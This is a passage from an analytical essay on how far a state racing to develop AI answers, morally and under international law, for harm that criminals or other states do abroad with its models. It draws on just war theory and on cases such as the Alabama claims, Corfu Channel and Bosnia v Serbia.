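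Which gap matters depends on what A publishes. If A's company released its best closed model, the hacking comparisons would be most relevant, because other open models would need several months to catch up. If A already had the best open model and its rival the second best, the gap between those two would matter more. Raschka found that on 3 December the leading Chinese open model, K3.1 Pro, was about three months ahead of its American counterpart, Amazon Ergo.

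These gaps may also make the rival look more independent than it is. American officials accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the hacking results give the accusation some support. If a rival's model depends on A's earlier work, A cannot cite it as proof that such a model would exist without A.

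For C, the date of the attack matters most. If B attacks in the third month, the rival's model does not exist yet, so A's excuse fails. C might have suffered a similar attack later, but it would have had more time to prepare. If B attacks in the twelfth month, B could have used either model, and by Parfit's reasoning A and the rival are both answerable.

The example also shows why A should be responsible for more than the 288 million dollars. The rival could say it added only 48 million (16 × 3) by publishing second. If each state answered only for the difference it made, they would answer for 336 million between them and nobody would answer for the other 432 million, even though none of the damage would have happened if neither had published.

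## How much enabled harm must count against the benefits of racing

After an attack, country C can ask how much of the damage state A is responsible for. But A's ministers have to decide whether to race before anyone knows whether an attack will happen. They expect the race to make their own people richer and safer, but also expect that someone will eventually use the technology to harm foreigners. They need to know how much that harm should count against the benefits, given that someone else will inflict it.

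Philosophers of war have worked on the same problem, because a state that goes to war often leads others to commit atrocities. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 set off an insurgency that killed thousands of Iraqi civilians. Before NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, its commander, Wesley Clark, told the American secretary of state that Serb forces would almost certainly attack civilians in response, and that NATO could not prevent it. Bazargan (2012), who later published as Bazargan-Forward, discusses both cases in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*. He asks how such harm affects a war's *proportionality*, the requirement that the good a war achieves be worth the harm for which the state fighting it is responsible.

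### Count none of it, all of it or part of it

According to what Bazargan calls the *Permissive View*, a state may leave enabled harm out of the calculation altogether. The usual argument for this combines two of the minister's earlier premises, that nobody causes another person's free act and that people answer only for what they cause. Bazargan replies with a case in which we can save ten innocent people either by killing one innocent person or by enabling somebody else to kill a million. If enabled deaths don't count, killing the one person is the worse option, so we are not just allowed but required to enable the million deaths.

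McMahan gives a smaller example in *Proportionality in the Afghanistan War*. Suppose I can keep my wallet only by provoking a mugger to react in a way that will kill bystanders. Their deaths surely count against my keeping it. The Permissive View also implies that A has no reason to spend anything on guarding a model for C's sake.

On the *Restrictive View*, enabled harm counts in full against both gang B and A. McMahan thinks there is much to be said for this view. He imagines a state with two equally effective ways of reaching a just aim. One will directly kill some innocent people as a side effect. The other will kill nobody directly but is certain to provoke the enemy into killing more innocent people. McMahan thinks the state should choose the way that leaves fewer innocent people dead. If provoked deaths had only half weight, the state would have to prefer provoking 19 deaths to causing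 10, because the 19 would count as 9.5.

Bazargan objects that the Restrictive View would forbid too many wars. He cites the philosopher David Rodin's suggestion that defeating Nazi Germany may have caused more harm than it averted. If the Allies had to count in full all the harm Germany did because they refused to give in, the view might forbid even their war. Bazargan suspects that, given how states now fight, virtually every war with a just cause would be unjust under this view.

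McMahan also considers an objection about blackmail. An evil man can kill millions of people by pressing a button, and is ready to press it whenever anyone opposes him. On the Restrictive View, he can make it wrong to resist him. McMahan accepts that the wicked have this power over people with scruples, and notes that discounting the harm they threaten would reduce this power but not remove it. He adds that defying one blackmailer may deter others, which counts in favour of resisting. In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, McMahan (2024) applies the same reasoning to real threats. He thinks the danger of nuclear escalation rules out direct NATO intervention in Ukraine. Russia could conceivably make even Ukraine's own defence disproportionate by threatening to starve countries that depend on imported grain.

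Neither objection helps A much. In both, the wrongdoer is the enemy the state is resisting, so counting his crimes in full rewards his willingness to commit them. But A is not racing against B. If A slows down to protect C's hospitals, B gains nothing and loses a tool. The blackmail objection would apply if A's rival threatened to arm gangs like B unless A stopped racing. And many AI programmes might pass a test that nearly every war would fail, since a programme can succeed without killing anybody.

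The *Intermediate View* is that enabled harm counts, but at a reduced weight. Bazargan attributes a version of it to the philosopher Thomas Hurka, but Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* describes a range of views, which differ in how much they discount and in which cases, and does not choose between them. One of them discounts harm in only two situations. In the first, the person who makes the wrongful choice is also the one who suffers, like a suicide bomber. In the second, the choice affects how much harm the state's act does but starts no new harmful process. Hurka's example is the bombing of Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which damaged water filtration plants. Some of the civilians who died afterwards would have lived if the Iraqi government had repaired the country's infrastructure sooner.

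On that version, the harm from B's attack would count in full against A, because the attack starts a new harmful process and its victims had no choice in it. The extra damage C's hospitals suffered because they had neglected to install updates might count for less.

Nobody has a principled way to set the discount in the Intermediate View. Hurka could find no abstract argument that settles it, and people disagree sharply about the cases. His later chapter *Proportionality and Necessity* describes a conflict between the thought that we have to take the world as we find it, including its wrongdoers, and the thought that wrongdoers should not gain moral protection from their own bad character. Only the second thought favours a discount, and it hardly applies to B, because A would not protect B by slowing down. The case for counting enabled harm in full is therefore stronger for a race than for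 a war.

### What the discount does to the calculation

Suppose we can measure benefits and harms in the same units. The race will bring A's people 400 units of benefit. It will also directly do 50 units of harm to foreigners, for example when a model under test breaks into a network abroad. There is a 20 per cent chance that it will enable misusers to do 3,000 units of harm to foreigners that nobody could have done with a model from elsewhere. The expected enabled harm is therefore 600 units (0.2 × 3,000).

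| Weight given to enabled harm | Harm that counts | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Permissive View) | 50 | +350 |
| 0.5 (one Intermediate View) | 350 | +50 |
| 0.58 (another Intermediate View) | 400 | about 0 |
| 1 (Restrictive View) | 650 | −250 |

The race breaks even when 400 − 50 − 600 × weight = 0, so the break-even weight is 350 ÷ 600, or about 0.58. A minister who thinks the right weight is 0.5 will approve the race and a colleague who thinks it is 0.65 will reject it, though neither could easily defend the exact number.

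The minister might also discount the same harm twice. The 20 per cent already includes the chance that nobody attacks, so only B's freedom could justify a further discount. A's lack of intent is not a reason to discount enabled harm more than direct harm, because A did not intend the 50 of direct harm either.

Better security could make the discount unnecessary. If enabled harm counts in full, racing breaks even when the chance of the attack is 350 ÷ 3,000, or about 11.7 per cent. If A cut the chance from 20 to 10 per cent at little cost, the expected enabled harm would fall to 300, and racing would have a net benefit of about 50 and pass even on the Restrictive View.

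We should also examine the figure of 400, because not every benefit can justify every harm. Hurka argues that economic growth cannot help to justify killing in a war, although economic damage counts against going to war. If half of A's 400 were growth and we left it out, the race would break even at a weight of only 0.25 (150 ÷ 600). A race is not a war, and outside war we let people build roads for economic reasons even though we know that some drivers will die on them. But those drivers use the roads too, whereas C's patients may get little from A's growth. McMahan (2014), in *Proportionality and Just Cause*, argues against Hurka that large economic benefits to some people can at least outweigh economic harm to others. On that view, we could weigh A's growth against C's bill for new computers, but it would not follow that we could weigh it against the deaths of C's patients.

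### Duties that cancel the discount

Bazargan is sympathetic to discounting enabled harm but rejects a constant discount, because he thinks the right weight depends on what the state owes the victims. He imagines a police force that cannot catch a serial killer but is holding his former associate, who has murdered fewer people and now hates him. If the police arm her and let her go, she will probably find and kill him, but they will have put another murderer on the streets. Bazargan thinks they may not do this even if it saves lives on balance, because preventing murder is their job, and so a murder they enable weighs as heavily as a death they cause themselves as a side effect.

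He thinks an occupying army has the same kind of duty because it is the political authority in the territory, whether or not it has any right to be. If its presence leads insurgents to kill civilians, those deaths count in full. If an army only bombs from the air, the harm that others do is still discounted, even if the bombs destroy the local police and crime rises, because the army does not govern anyone there.

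The occupier might reply that it is doing everything it can to stop the insurgents. Bazargan answers that the occupier knowingly brought about the killings it would have a duty to prevent, and that it could still stop them by leaving. He allows that an occupation can still be justifiable if it averts something sufficiently worse.

Bazargan's argument about occupiers does not remove A's discount, because A does not govern C. But he also says that a promise or a friendship, and not only public office, can create such a duty. A might therefore have a similar duty towards foreigners that comes from something other than governing them.

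Anyone who wants to keep the discount for some enablers needs a narrower reason for denying it to A than that A created the danger, as the woman who poisoned the teapot did. Everyone who enables harm helps to create a danger, so that reason would deny all of them the discount, and the Intermediate View would be no different from the Restrictive View. Bazargan also lets his bomber keep the discount, even though it creates a danger too.

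*Control* is another candidate. Police officers and occupiers have power over the places where people need protection. A has no such power in C, which has its own police. But C's police can do nothing about a model running on servers in A, which only A's side can switch off. Power alone does not create a special duty, since a strong swimmer on a beach is not a lifeguard. But a swimmer who has taken a child out in his boat is more than a bystander if the child falls in.

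A is like the boat owner as long as it both fosters the model and can control who uses it. This ground for responsibility is narrower than creating a danger, because it excludes someone who sells bolt cutters and has no control over them afterwards. It applies most clearly to remote access, but A also has control before a theft or an open release. If A knowingly gives up that control, Bazargan's reply to the occupier applies to A as well.

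A *promise* is the clearest ground for counting enabled harm in full. Suppose A signs an agreement with C to keep its most dangerous models away from criminals, and C spends less on its own defences as a result. If criminals then use those models to harm C, all of that harm counts, and in the example the benefits of racing fall short by 250. A speech in favour of safe AI would not have this effect, because A would have promised C nothing definite. Since a state that promises nothing has a better claim to the discount, C should ask for the promise in return for something A wants, such as minerals for making chips.

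### Whether a racing state is like a rebel

A's ministers may say that a people fighting for its life cannot be expected to worry about what criminals will do elsewhere. An argument from the debate about humanitarian intervention supports them. In its example, a government is about to murder or enslave its citizens, who could overthrow it quickly and with few deaths. But their success would frighten a foreign dictator into killing his own citizens, and those killings would outweigh everything the rebels achieved. Many people would say that the citizens have a right to rebel anyway, not merely that we should forgive them for it. If so, rebels defending their basic rights may disregard mediated harm.

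People commonly assume that a foreign state that helped the rebels would have to count the dictator's killings. There are three possible reasons for asking more of it.

- *Foresight.* States have intelligence services and can predict such reactions better than rebels can. But even rebels who knew exactly what the dictator would do seem entitled to save themselves, and there is no good evidence that interventions provoke more of this harm than rebellions do.
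- *Duty of care.* A state has a general duty of care to all foreigners, so it may not favour those it rescues over those the dictator kills, whereas rebels have special duties to their own people. But the intervening state may have a special duty too, for example if it put the rebels' oppressor in power.
- *Cost.* The rebels will die or live in slavery if they hold back, while the intervening state can stay at home. But a bodyguard may do for a client what the client could rightly do for himself, so perhaps a state may act on the rebels' behalf in the same way. A police officer could not, because he has to protect everyone equally, but states have not taken on that role for the whole world.

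None of these reasons works in every case, so a state that intervenes may sometimes have as much freedom as the rebels. A racing state seems to be in an even better position, because it acts for its own citizens, to whom it has special duties and who would be worse off if it held back.

But A differs from the rebels in other ways. The rebels only give a motive to a dictator who already has the means to kill, but A's race gives B the means. A closer comparison would be rebels who leave crates of explosives in the street on their way to the palace, and a gang picks them up. Their right to rebel does not cover leaving the crates there if they could have locked them away first. The rebels in the original case also face certain disaster, whereas a state that races usually fears something that may never happen.

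If A is racing for *survival*, it may still have some of the rebels' freedom. Hurka describes a country under attack from its eastern neighbour. If it defends itself successfully, its western neighbour will see how useful an army can be and build up its own, leading to an arms race and then a war further west. Hurka thinks the country may still defend itself, and that such distant harm is a better objection to a third party that chooses to intervene. A might make the same argument if losing the race would mean conquest.

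This freedom has limits. Hurka thinks that a military defence of Czechoslovakia against the Soviet invasion of 1968 would have been wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. McMahan, writing about Ukraine, goes further and thinks that harm to third countries could make even a victim's own defence disproportionate. Those who defend the rebels would have to reject that view or find a difference between the cases. A's freedom is limited in any case, because the danger of conquest is seldom certain. If ministers think that coming second would bring a 5 per cent chance of conquest, they should count 5 per cent of the loss from conquest, just as they count 20 per cent of the harm to C. They can count it only to the extent that racing reduces the danger, and racing may not do so if the rival speeds up in response.

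If A is racing for *advantage*, the comparison with rebels does not help justify the harm to C. McMahan calls the preservation of American global dominance a wholly inadequate reason for continuing the war in Afghanistan, because nobody there had done anything that would justify killing them for that purpose. C's patients have likewise done nothing that would justify harming them for the sake of A's lead. A may seek an advantage by building better products than its rivals, as companies do, but it has to count the harm to C.

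### How far A may favour its own people

A's ministers may accept that enabled harm counts in full and still defend the race by giving extra weight to their own citizens. In the example, the benefit of 400 outweighs the harm of 650 to foreigners only if benefits to A's citizens count more than 1.625 times (650 ÷ 400) as much as foreigners' losses.

McMahan thinks that the American government should give more weight to economic benefits for Americans than to equal benefits for foreigners. But partiality is much harder to defend when it involves harming someone. A father may save his daughter's life rather than the lives of five strangers, but he may not kill one stranger to divide the organs among five daughters.

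Hurka thinks we may show some partiality even when we do harm, provided that we do not aim at the harm. He imagines a father who can stop a man from killing his daughter only by throwing a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Hurka thinks the father may throw it, perhaps even if it would kill more than one bystander. But the father may let more strangers die to save his daughter than he may kill as a side effect of saving her. In the later chapter, Hurka applies this to states. A state may perhaps save its own citizens from a natural disaster instead of saving several times as many foreigners, but it may not kill that many foreigners to save its citizens from terrorists.

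Some philosophers allow less than this. Judith Jarvis Thomson denies that we may kill a bystander even to save our own lives. McMahan suggests a test for side effects in war that leaves little room for favouring compatriots. Under it, if we would find the ratio of sacrifice to benefit too high when the victims are our fellow citizens, we should find it too high when they are foreigners. A's ministers would hardly accept a 20 per cent chance of harm of 3,000 to A's own hospitals for a benefit of 400.

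Others defend more partiality, but on grounds that may not help A. Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, argues that our duties to protect loved ones from the severe harms of war can override some other people's right to life. That could support a race for survival, but hardly a race for advantage. Even if a father may throw a grenade to save his daughter's life, he may not throw one to get her into a better school. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* defends partiality between compatriots against the objection that we may not kill for them in other contexts. It replies that a relationship can give us reasons to favour someone in some contexts, or with some goods, but not in others. If so, A cannot assume that because it may fairly favour its own citizens in its welfare budget, it may also favour them when doing so endangers C.

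An agent must give up less to avoid enabling harm than to avoid doing it, and more than to avoid allowing it. A state that enables harm should therefore be allowed more partiality toward its own people than one that does harm, and less than one that allows it. Suppose A may count its own people's interests 3 times as much as foreigners' when it withholds aid, but only 1.2 times as much when it does harm. The race requires a factor of 1.625, which is nearer to the figure for doing harm. The race then passes only if the factor for enabling harm is at least 1.625, and nobody has a method for working out that factor.

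A's ministers might try to combine this extra partiality with a discount. For simplicity, the table applies the same degree of partiality to all the harm.

| Weight of compatriots' benefits | Weight of enabled harm | Benefit | Harm | Does the race pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 600 | 650 | No |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 480 | 500 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 600 | 500 | Yes |

The race passes only with both concessions. But if the weight rises from 1.2 to 1.5 because B does the harm and A only enables it, A cannot use the same fact again to reduce the harm from 600 to 450.

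### A fast race or a slower one

So far the example has compared racing with doing nothing, but A's choice is more often between developing AI fast and developing it more slowly. Just war theory has a separate requirement for such choices, that war be a last resort. Hurka treats this as a comparative test of proportionality, in which war is permissible only if its benefits minus its harms are greater than those of every alternative.

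Suppose A could take an extra year to improve security, which would lose it some of the benefits but cut the chance of enabling the harm of 3,000 to 5 per cent.

| | Race | Slower, with better security |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to A's people | 400 | 330 |
| Direct harm to foreigners | 50 | 40 |
| Expected enabled harm | 600 | 150 |
| Result if enabled harm counts for nothing | +350 | +290 |
| Result at half weight | +50 | +215 |
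| Result at full weight | −250 | +140 |

If enabled harm counts at half weight, the race considered alone is worth its harms, but the slower programme is far better. Compared with the slower programme, racing gains A's people 60 after we subtract the direct harm, and it adds 450 of enabled harm. Racing is therefore better only if enabled harm has a weight below 60 ÷ 450, or about 0.13. A minister defending the race needs something close to the Permissive View, even though an ordinary discount seemed to be enough when we considered the race alone.

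The minister's best reply is that a slower programme would let the rival win, and A would then lose much more than 70 of benefit. If the slower programme's benefit were 100 instead of 330, it would score −15 at half weight, and racing would be better. The dispute is therefore largely about facts, such as how far ahead the rival is and what it would do with its lead. A also has a reason to find out whether the rival would slow down too, because A would lose much less by waiting if it did.

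Even if A was right to race, C may have a claim to compensation. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, argues that civilians have a right to compensation for harm they suffer in a just war, even when that harm is proportionate. If the unjust aggressor cannot or will not pay, he places the duty on those who authorise or do the harm and also benefit from it. He is writing about harm that the just side does itself. But A's ministers also authorised the danger to C for the benefit of their own people, and a gang like B is unlikely to pay for the hospitals.

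## What international law holds a state to

Country C could have a sound moral claim against state A and still lose in law, because international lawyers use a narrower idea of responsibility. Most of them start from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, worked on the articles for nearly four decades. They are not a treaty, but few states have objected to their substance, and much of it probably binds states as custom, which is practice that states follow because they accept it as law.

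Under the articles, C must show that the conduct counts as A's own (*attribution of conduct*) and that it breached one of A's obligations. Failing to act counts as conduct when the law requires action. Without a breach, C has no claim under the articles, however large its losses. Whether a state should sometimes pay for harm from lawful but dangerous activities is a separate question.

C could argue that gang B's attack on the hospitals was A's own act, that A assisted it, or that A broke a duty to prevent it.

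### Was the attack A's own act?

Article 4 attributes to a state everything that its organs do in an official capacity, from the cabinet down to a town council, including commercial dealings. If A's trade ministry approved B's order, the approval was A's act. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their powers or disobey instructions, so the export official who supplied B against clear orders still acted for A. An official who copied the weights at night to sell them privately probably did not act for A. In *Mallén*, an American official attacked a Mexican consul twice, and a claims commission attributed to the United States only the attack in which he abused his official position.

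The company that trained the model is private, and Article 5 covers private bodies only when they use governmental powers given to them by law. If the law gives a railway company police powers, an arrest by its officers is an act of the state, but the sale of a ticket is not. Selling access to a model is much more like selling a ticket. The answer might change if A passed a law that let the company, instead of a licensing office, decide which foreigners may buy dangerous models.

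Under Article 8, a state is also responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, considered American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Although the United States had subsidised the contras heavily, the Court would not attribute their abuses to it without proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control", but even under that test, financing and equipping a group was not enough. A's dealings with B amount to at most one approved order, which falls far short of both tests.

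Even if A owned the company, that alone would not make the company's acts A's own. The Commission makes an exception if a state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. If A used its shares to force the company to publish the weights, the publication would be A's act, but B's attack still would not be. The Commission also treats a government's guidance to private firms as the government's own act, so if one of A's ministries urged companies to release their models, the urging would be A's act, though it might not breach any obligation.

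Finally, under Article 11 a state becomes responsible for someone else's conduct if it later adopts that conduct as its own. In November 1979 militant students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ found that Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy, but that the occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini announced that it would continue. Approval alone is not enough. If a minister in A praised B's attack, the attack would not become A's act, but it could if A announced that it was keeping B's access open to put pressure on C.

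These rules are largely settled, apart from the dispute about control, and B's attack falls outside all of them. If B stole the AI, it acted against A's wishes, and if B was a customer, it acted for its own purposes. The attack would count as A's only in unusual cases, for example if A's intelligence service gave B its targets.

### Did A assist a wrongful act?

Article 16 makes a state responsible if it aids or assists another state in a wrongful act. The assisting state must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the assisting state did it. The help must contribute significantly to the act, but it need not be essential.

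C's argument fails because Article 16 covers only help given to "another state", and B is a criminal gang. The article would not apply even if the ministry had read B's plan before it approved the sale, so a state that knowingly helps criminals is in a better position under it than one that knowingly helps a government. Other rules cover some of these cases. A state must not arm rebels to coerce another state, for example, and the ICJ held the United States responsible on this basis for its own support for the contras, though not for most of what they did. But an official who sells B a model for the fee is not trying to coerce C, so that rule would not apply.

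Suppose instead that the buyer was the army of another state, E, and that E's soldiers attacked the hospitals. Article 16 would then apply, and the dispute would be about A's state of mind. The text requires only knowledge, but the Commission says in its commentary that the assisting state must have intended to facilitate the wrongful act. A ministry that knew of E's plan and cared only about the money would be responsible under the text but perhaps not under the commentary.

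Those who prefer the text can point out that governments almost never want their customers to commit crimes, so a test of intent would excuse nearly every seller. Supporters of an intent test fear that ordinary trade and aid would otherwise become too risky, since many governments break international law in some way. A common compromise is that a state intends any result it is virtually certain will happen. On all of these views, A is not responsible under Article 16 if its official sees only a 30 per cent chance of an attack, although the clear-risk test for arms exports would stop that official from going ahead.

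C would face two more obstacles. According to the Commission, if the wrongful act would clearly have happened anyway, the assisting state does not have to compensate for the act itself. This gives some legal support to the minister who says that a rival would have supplied the model. The ICJ also will not judge one state if it must first decide whether an absent state acted lawfully, unless the absent state consents. E could therefore block C's case against A by withholding consent.

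### Ships from Liverpool and mines off Albania

C's best argument is that A owed it a duty of prevention, because such a duty can apply no matter who the attacker is. The most famous early test of this duty came during the American Civil War, when a Liverpool yard built a vessel known as No. 290 for the Confederacy. American diplomats warned the British government, but its order to detain the ship came too late. The ship took on guns near Terceira in the Azores and, as the cruiser *Alabama*, captured and destroyed about seventy American vessels.

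In 1871 Britain and the United States agreed to arbitrate American claims for damage done by Confederate cruisers. They agreed on three rules, which required a neutral government to use *due diligence*, or reasonable effort, to stop anyone in its territory from equipping a ship that it had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly power. *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872), signed by four of the five arbitrators, held that a government must exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure creates for others. It found that Britain had not done so, and rejected Britain's defense that its own laws gave it too little power to act. It awarded the United States 15.5 million dollars in gold, but nothing for lost future earnings or the cost of hunting the cruisers.

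Britain did not have to pay for every ship. The *Shenandoah* had left London as a merchant vessel, and the arbitrators unanimously found that Britain had been diligent enough up to that point. But the authorities in Melbourne later let the ship secretly recruit men in the port, and the tribunal held Britain responsible, by three votes to two, for everything the *Shenandoah* did after leaving Melbourne. Likewise, a government that was not at fault when a company released a model could become responsible later if it learned of an attack and let the attacker get more help.

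The comparison favours C, especially if A ignored warnings or says it had no law to stop the company. But the case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Britain accepted the three rules for that arbitration without conceding that they were law when the ships sailed. The rules also concerned neutrality in war and ships built or adapted for fighting, whereas most buyers of a general-purpose model want it for peaceful work.

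The modern duty comes from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ inferred from Albania's close watch over the strait that Albania must have known about the mines, and held it responsible for giving no warning. It did not find that Albania had laid them. The Court said that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights. Britain recovered the full amount of its claim, although another state had laid the mines.

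The *no-harm rule* is a separate duty that begins earlier. Its best-known source is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, over fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada that damaged land in the United States. The tribunal held that a state must protect other states against injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. Today the rule requires a state to take appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least reduce the risk, even if the activity causing it is lawful. *Corfu Channel* would require A to act once it knew about B's attack, whereas the no-harm rule might require A to have the model tested before anyone attacked.

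The no-harm rule is well established for pollution, but it is less certain that it covers software. The Commission's separate articles on preventing such harm, also from 2001, deal with activities that do damage through their physical consequences, such as fumes or floods. C could say that its patients suffered physically, but A would reply that nothing physical crossed the border.

### Bosnia v Serbia

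The ICJ took all three steps in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. The Court found that this was genocide. Serbia had given that army money and supplies and paid some of its officers, so Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible for the genocide itself.

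The Court disagreed. It found that the Bosnian Serb army was not an organ of Serbia and did not depend on Serbia so completely that the Court could treat it as one. The evidence did not show that Serbia had ordered the killings or had effective control of the operation, and the Court refused to apply the looser test of overall control. By 11 votes to 4, it also rejected the charge of complicity. Serbia had supplied considerable aid, but Bosnia had not proved that Serbia's leaders clearly knew, when they supplied it, that genocide was about to take place or under way. The Court left open whether an accomplice must also share the killers' aim.

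The Court held, by 12 votes to 3, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. It interpreted this duty, which comes from the Genocide Convention, as requiring states to use all means reasonably available to them, not to guarantee success. How much a state must do depends largely on its influence over the likely perpetrators. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, that there is a serious risk. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state and knew of the danger, but it could not show that it had done anything to prevent the massacre. The possibility that its efforts would have failed was no defence, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

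Bosnia nevertheless received no compensation. The Court required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between Serbia's failure and the deaths, and the evidence did not show with sufficient certainty that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. The Court formally declared that Serbia had broken the law and considered this adequate satisfaction. It also found that Serbia had failed in its duty to punish genocide by not handing over the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić for trial.

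In *Corfu Channel*, by contrast, a warning would have given the ships a chance to turn back. The export version of the hospital case resembles *Corfu Channel*, because the company could have stopped the later attacks by closing B's account. The theft version is closer to Srebrenica. In the earlier example, a year's delay would have cut the chance of theft from 30 to 10 per cent. If B did steal the model, there is about a two-thirds chance that the delay would have prevented it ((30 − 10) ÷ 30), assuming that better security would have prevented some thefts and caused none. That would satisfy a court that applies a "more likely than not" standard, but it might not be certain enough for the ICJ.

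The judges were interpreting the Genocide Convention and said they were not setting a general rule for every duty to prevent. No comparable treaty obliges A to prevent AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, so C has to rely on the more general duties.

### Leaked hacking tools

The closest legal analysis of the theft version is *Scenario 07* of the *International cyber law: interactive toolkit*, hosted online by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. In the scenario, as with EternalBlue, unknown attackers obtain a state's hacking tools, and another state's armed forces use them in a ransomware campaign. The toolkit lists six conditions that must all hold before the first state is in breach of due diligence. The last column below applies them to the export version of the hospital case.

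| Condition | Leaked hacking tools, according to the toolkit | B's use of a model on servers in A |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acts contrary to the victim state's rights | Doubtful, because the leak is only a remote cause | Disputed, because B is not a state |
| The act comes from or through the state's territory, or computers under its control | Doubtful, because the state no longer had sole control of the tools | Yes |
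| The act would be unlawful if the state itself did it | Doubtful, because no general rule forbids handing such tools over | Yes, if A may not shut down C's hospitals |
| The consequences for the victim state are serious | Uncertain | Yes |
| The state knows of the act, or should know | Yes, at the latest when researchers confirm whose tools they are | Only if someone tells A or the signs are plain |
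| The state fails to take all feasible measures | Yes, because it did not inform the software makers | Yes, if A lets the account stay open |

The toolkit concludes that it would be difficult to establish a breach over the leak, partly because it is unclear which act to judge, and either choice fails one of the conditions for a breach. The leak took place on the state's own computers, but no general rule forbids a state to give its tools away. The ransomware campaign may well be something a state is forbidden to do itself, but it did not come from the state's territory.

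The export version avoids this problem because the attack passes through A. The facts resemble *Corfu Channel*, with the server in place of the strait. In the theft and open-release versions, B can run the model anywhere, and the conditions are much harder for C to meet. A's obligations would therefore be greatest where A's side has kept the most control.

According to the toolkit, a state that sells its hacking tools would be responsible for the buyer's later operations with them only if those operations were attributable to the state, for example because it also directed and controlled the buyer.

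Experts also disagree about which rights a cyberattack violates. Most governments that have taken a position consider violating another state's sovereignty unlawful in itself. Britain accepts sovereignty as a principle but denies that it is a separate rule that a state can break. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports agreement that disabling computers can violate sovereignty, but not on how serious the loss must be. Lawyers are also divided on whether a gang can violate a state's sovereignty at all, so A could argue that B committed a crime against the hospitals without infringing any right of C as a state.

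### Whether cyber due diligence is binding

A could also deny that it owes any such duty online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but called this a voluntary norm. Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada have described it similarly. The *Tallinn Manual* treats the duty as existing law. The toolkit names twelve states that share this view, including France, Germany, Japan and Australia, but not the United States or China, the two leading states in the AI race.

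Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, consider this debate misplaced. They think international law applies to cyberspace by default unless states agree otherwise, so C does not need a special cyber rule and can rely on a "patchwork" of older duties, including the *Corfu Channel* principle, the no-harm rule, human rights law and, in armed conflict, humanitarian law. They also note that during the COVID-19 pandemic more than 130 scholars and practitioners endorsed a statement that states already have obligations to prevent cyberattacks on health care from their territory. C needs such an obligation to exist, but the signatories spoke for themselves, and scholars cannot create customary law without states.

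Jensen and Watts (2017), in *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, found the duty "thinly supported" and thought it too uncertain for states to rely on with confidence. Several governments have since endorsed it, so that judgement is now less secure. They worried more about what would happen if states did accept a clear and demanding duty.

That worry concerns *countermeasures*, normally unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The injured state must usually first demand that the other stop. Its response must be proportionate and temporary, and must not involve force. Countermeasures are lawful only against a state. If C cannot find out who B is, it can do little unless A has broken a duty of its own. A duty of due diligence would let C act against A for failing to stop the attack, perhaps by suspending a trade agreement.

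Jensen and Watts see the appeal of this duty but fear that it could do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. More duties would mean more breaches, and so more retaliation. Governments that grew used to breaking rules as countermeasures might come to respect those rules less, and might invest in retaliation instead of joint defences. The real attacker would go unpunished and could move to servers in another country. Poor states would suffer most if the duty included monitoring networks, because many could not do it.

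The last point is a good reason not to require constant monitoring, and most supporters of the duty do not require it. It does not excuse a rich state that knows about an attack and could stop it with a telephone call. The danger of retaliation is harder to dismiss when both sides are racing to develop AI. A rival could hack A's data centres and call it a countermeasure, and if it was wrong about the facts, it would have broken the law. But without the duty, C could only protest or take other unfriendly but lawful steps while the attack went on.

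Another proposal would change the rules of responsibility themselves. In *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) notes that the Commission considered due diligence while drafting its articles but included no provision on it. He argues that it could become a general rule for determining when states are responsible for the conduct of non-state actors. This would help close the gap that Article 16 leaves, but he presents it as a direction for future practice, not as current law.

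### What lawyers have argued for AI

No treaty or judgment yet establishes what a state owes foreigners for harm that others do with AI developed on its territory. Scholars have tried to derive an answer from older rules, but their conclusions are proposals even where the rules are settled.

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that a state can be responsible even before it deploys a system. She says a state breaks the law if it fails to ensure that developers comply with its international obligations and build them into the design, which she calls "compliance-by-design". This duty would apply when A's armed forces order a hacking model, but much less clearly when a company trains one for sale. Even in the military case, designing the model to refuse to attack hospitals would not protect C for long, because a thief can retrain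 the model.

Boutin also points out that, besides paying compensation, a state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it and offer appropriate guarantees that it will not happen again. This is settled law, and C might value these obligations more than compensation. If A is still letting a company run a dangerous model with poor security, C has a strong interest in better security before the next theft, but C must first show that the poor security breaches a duty A owes it.

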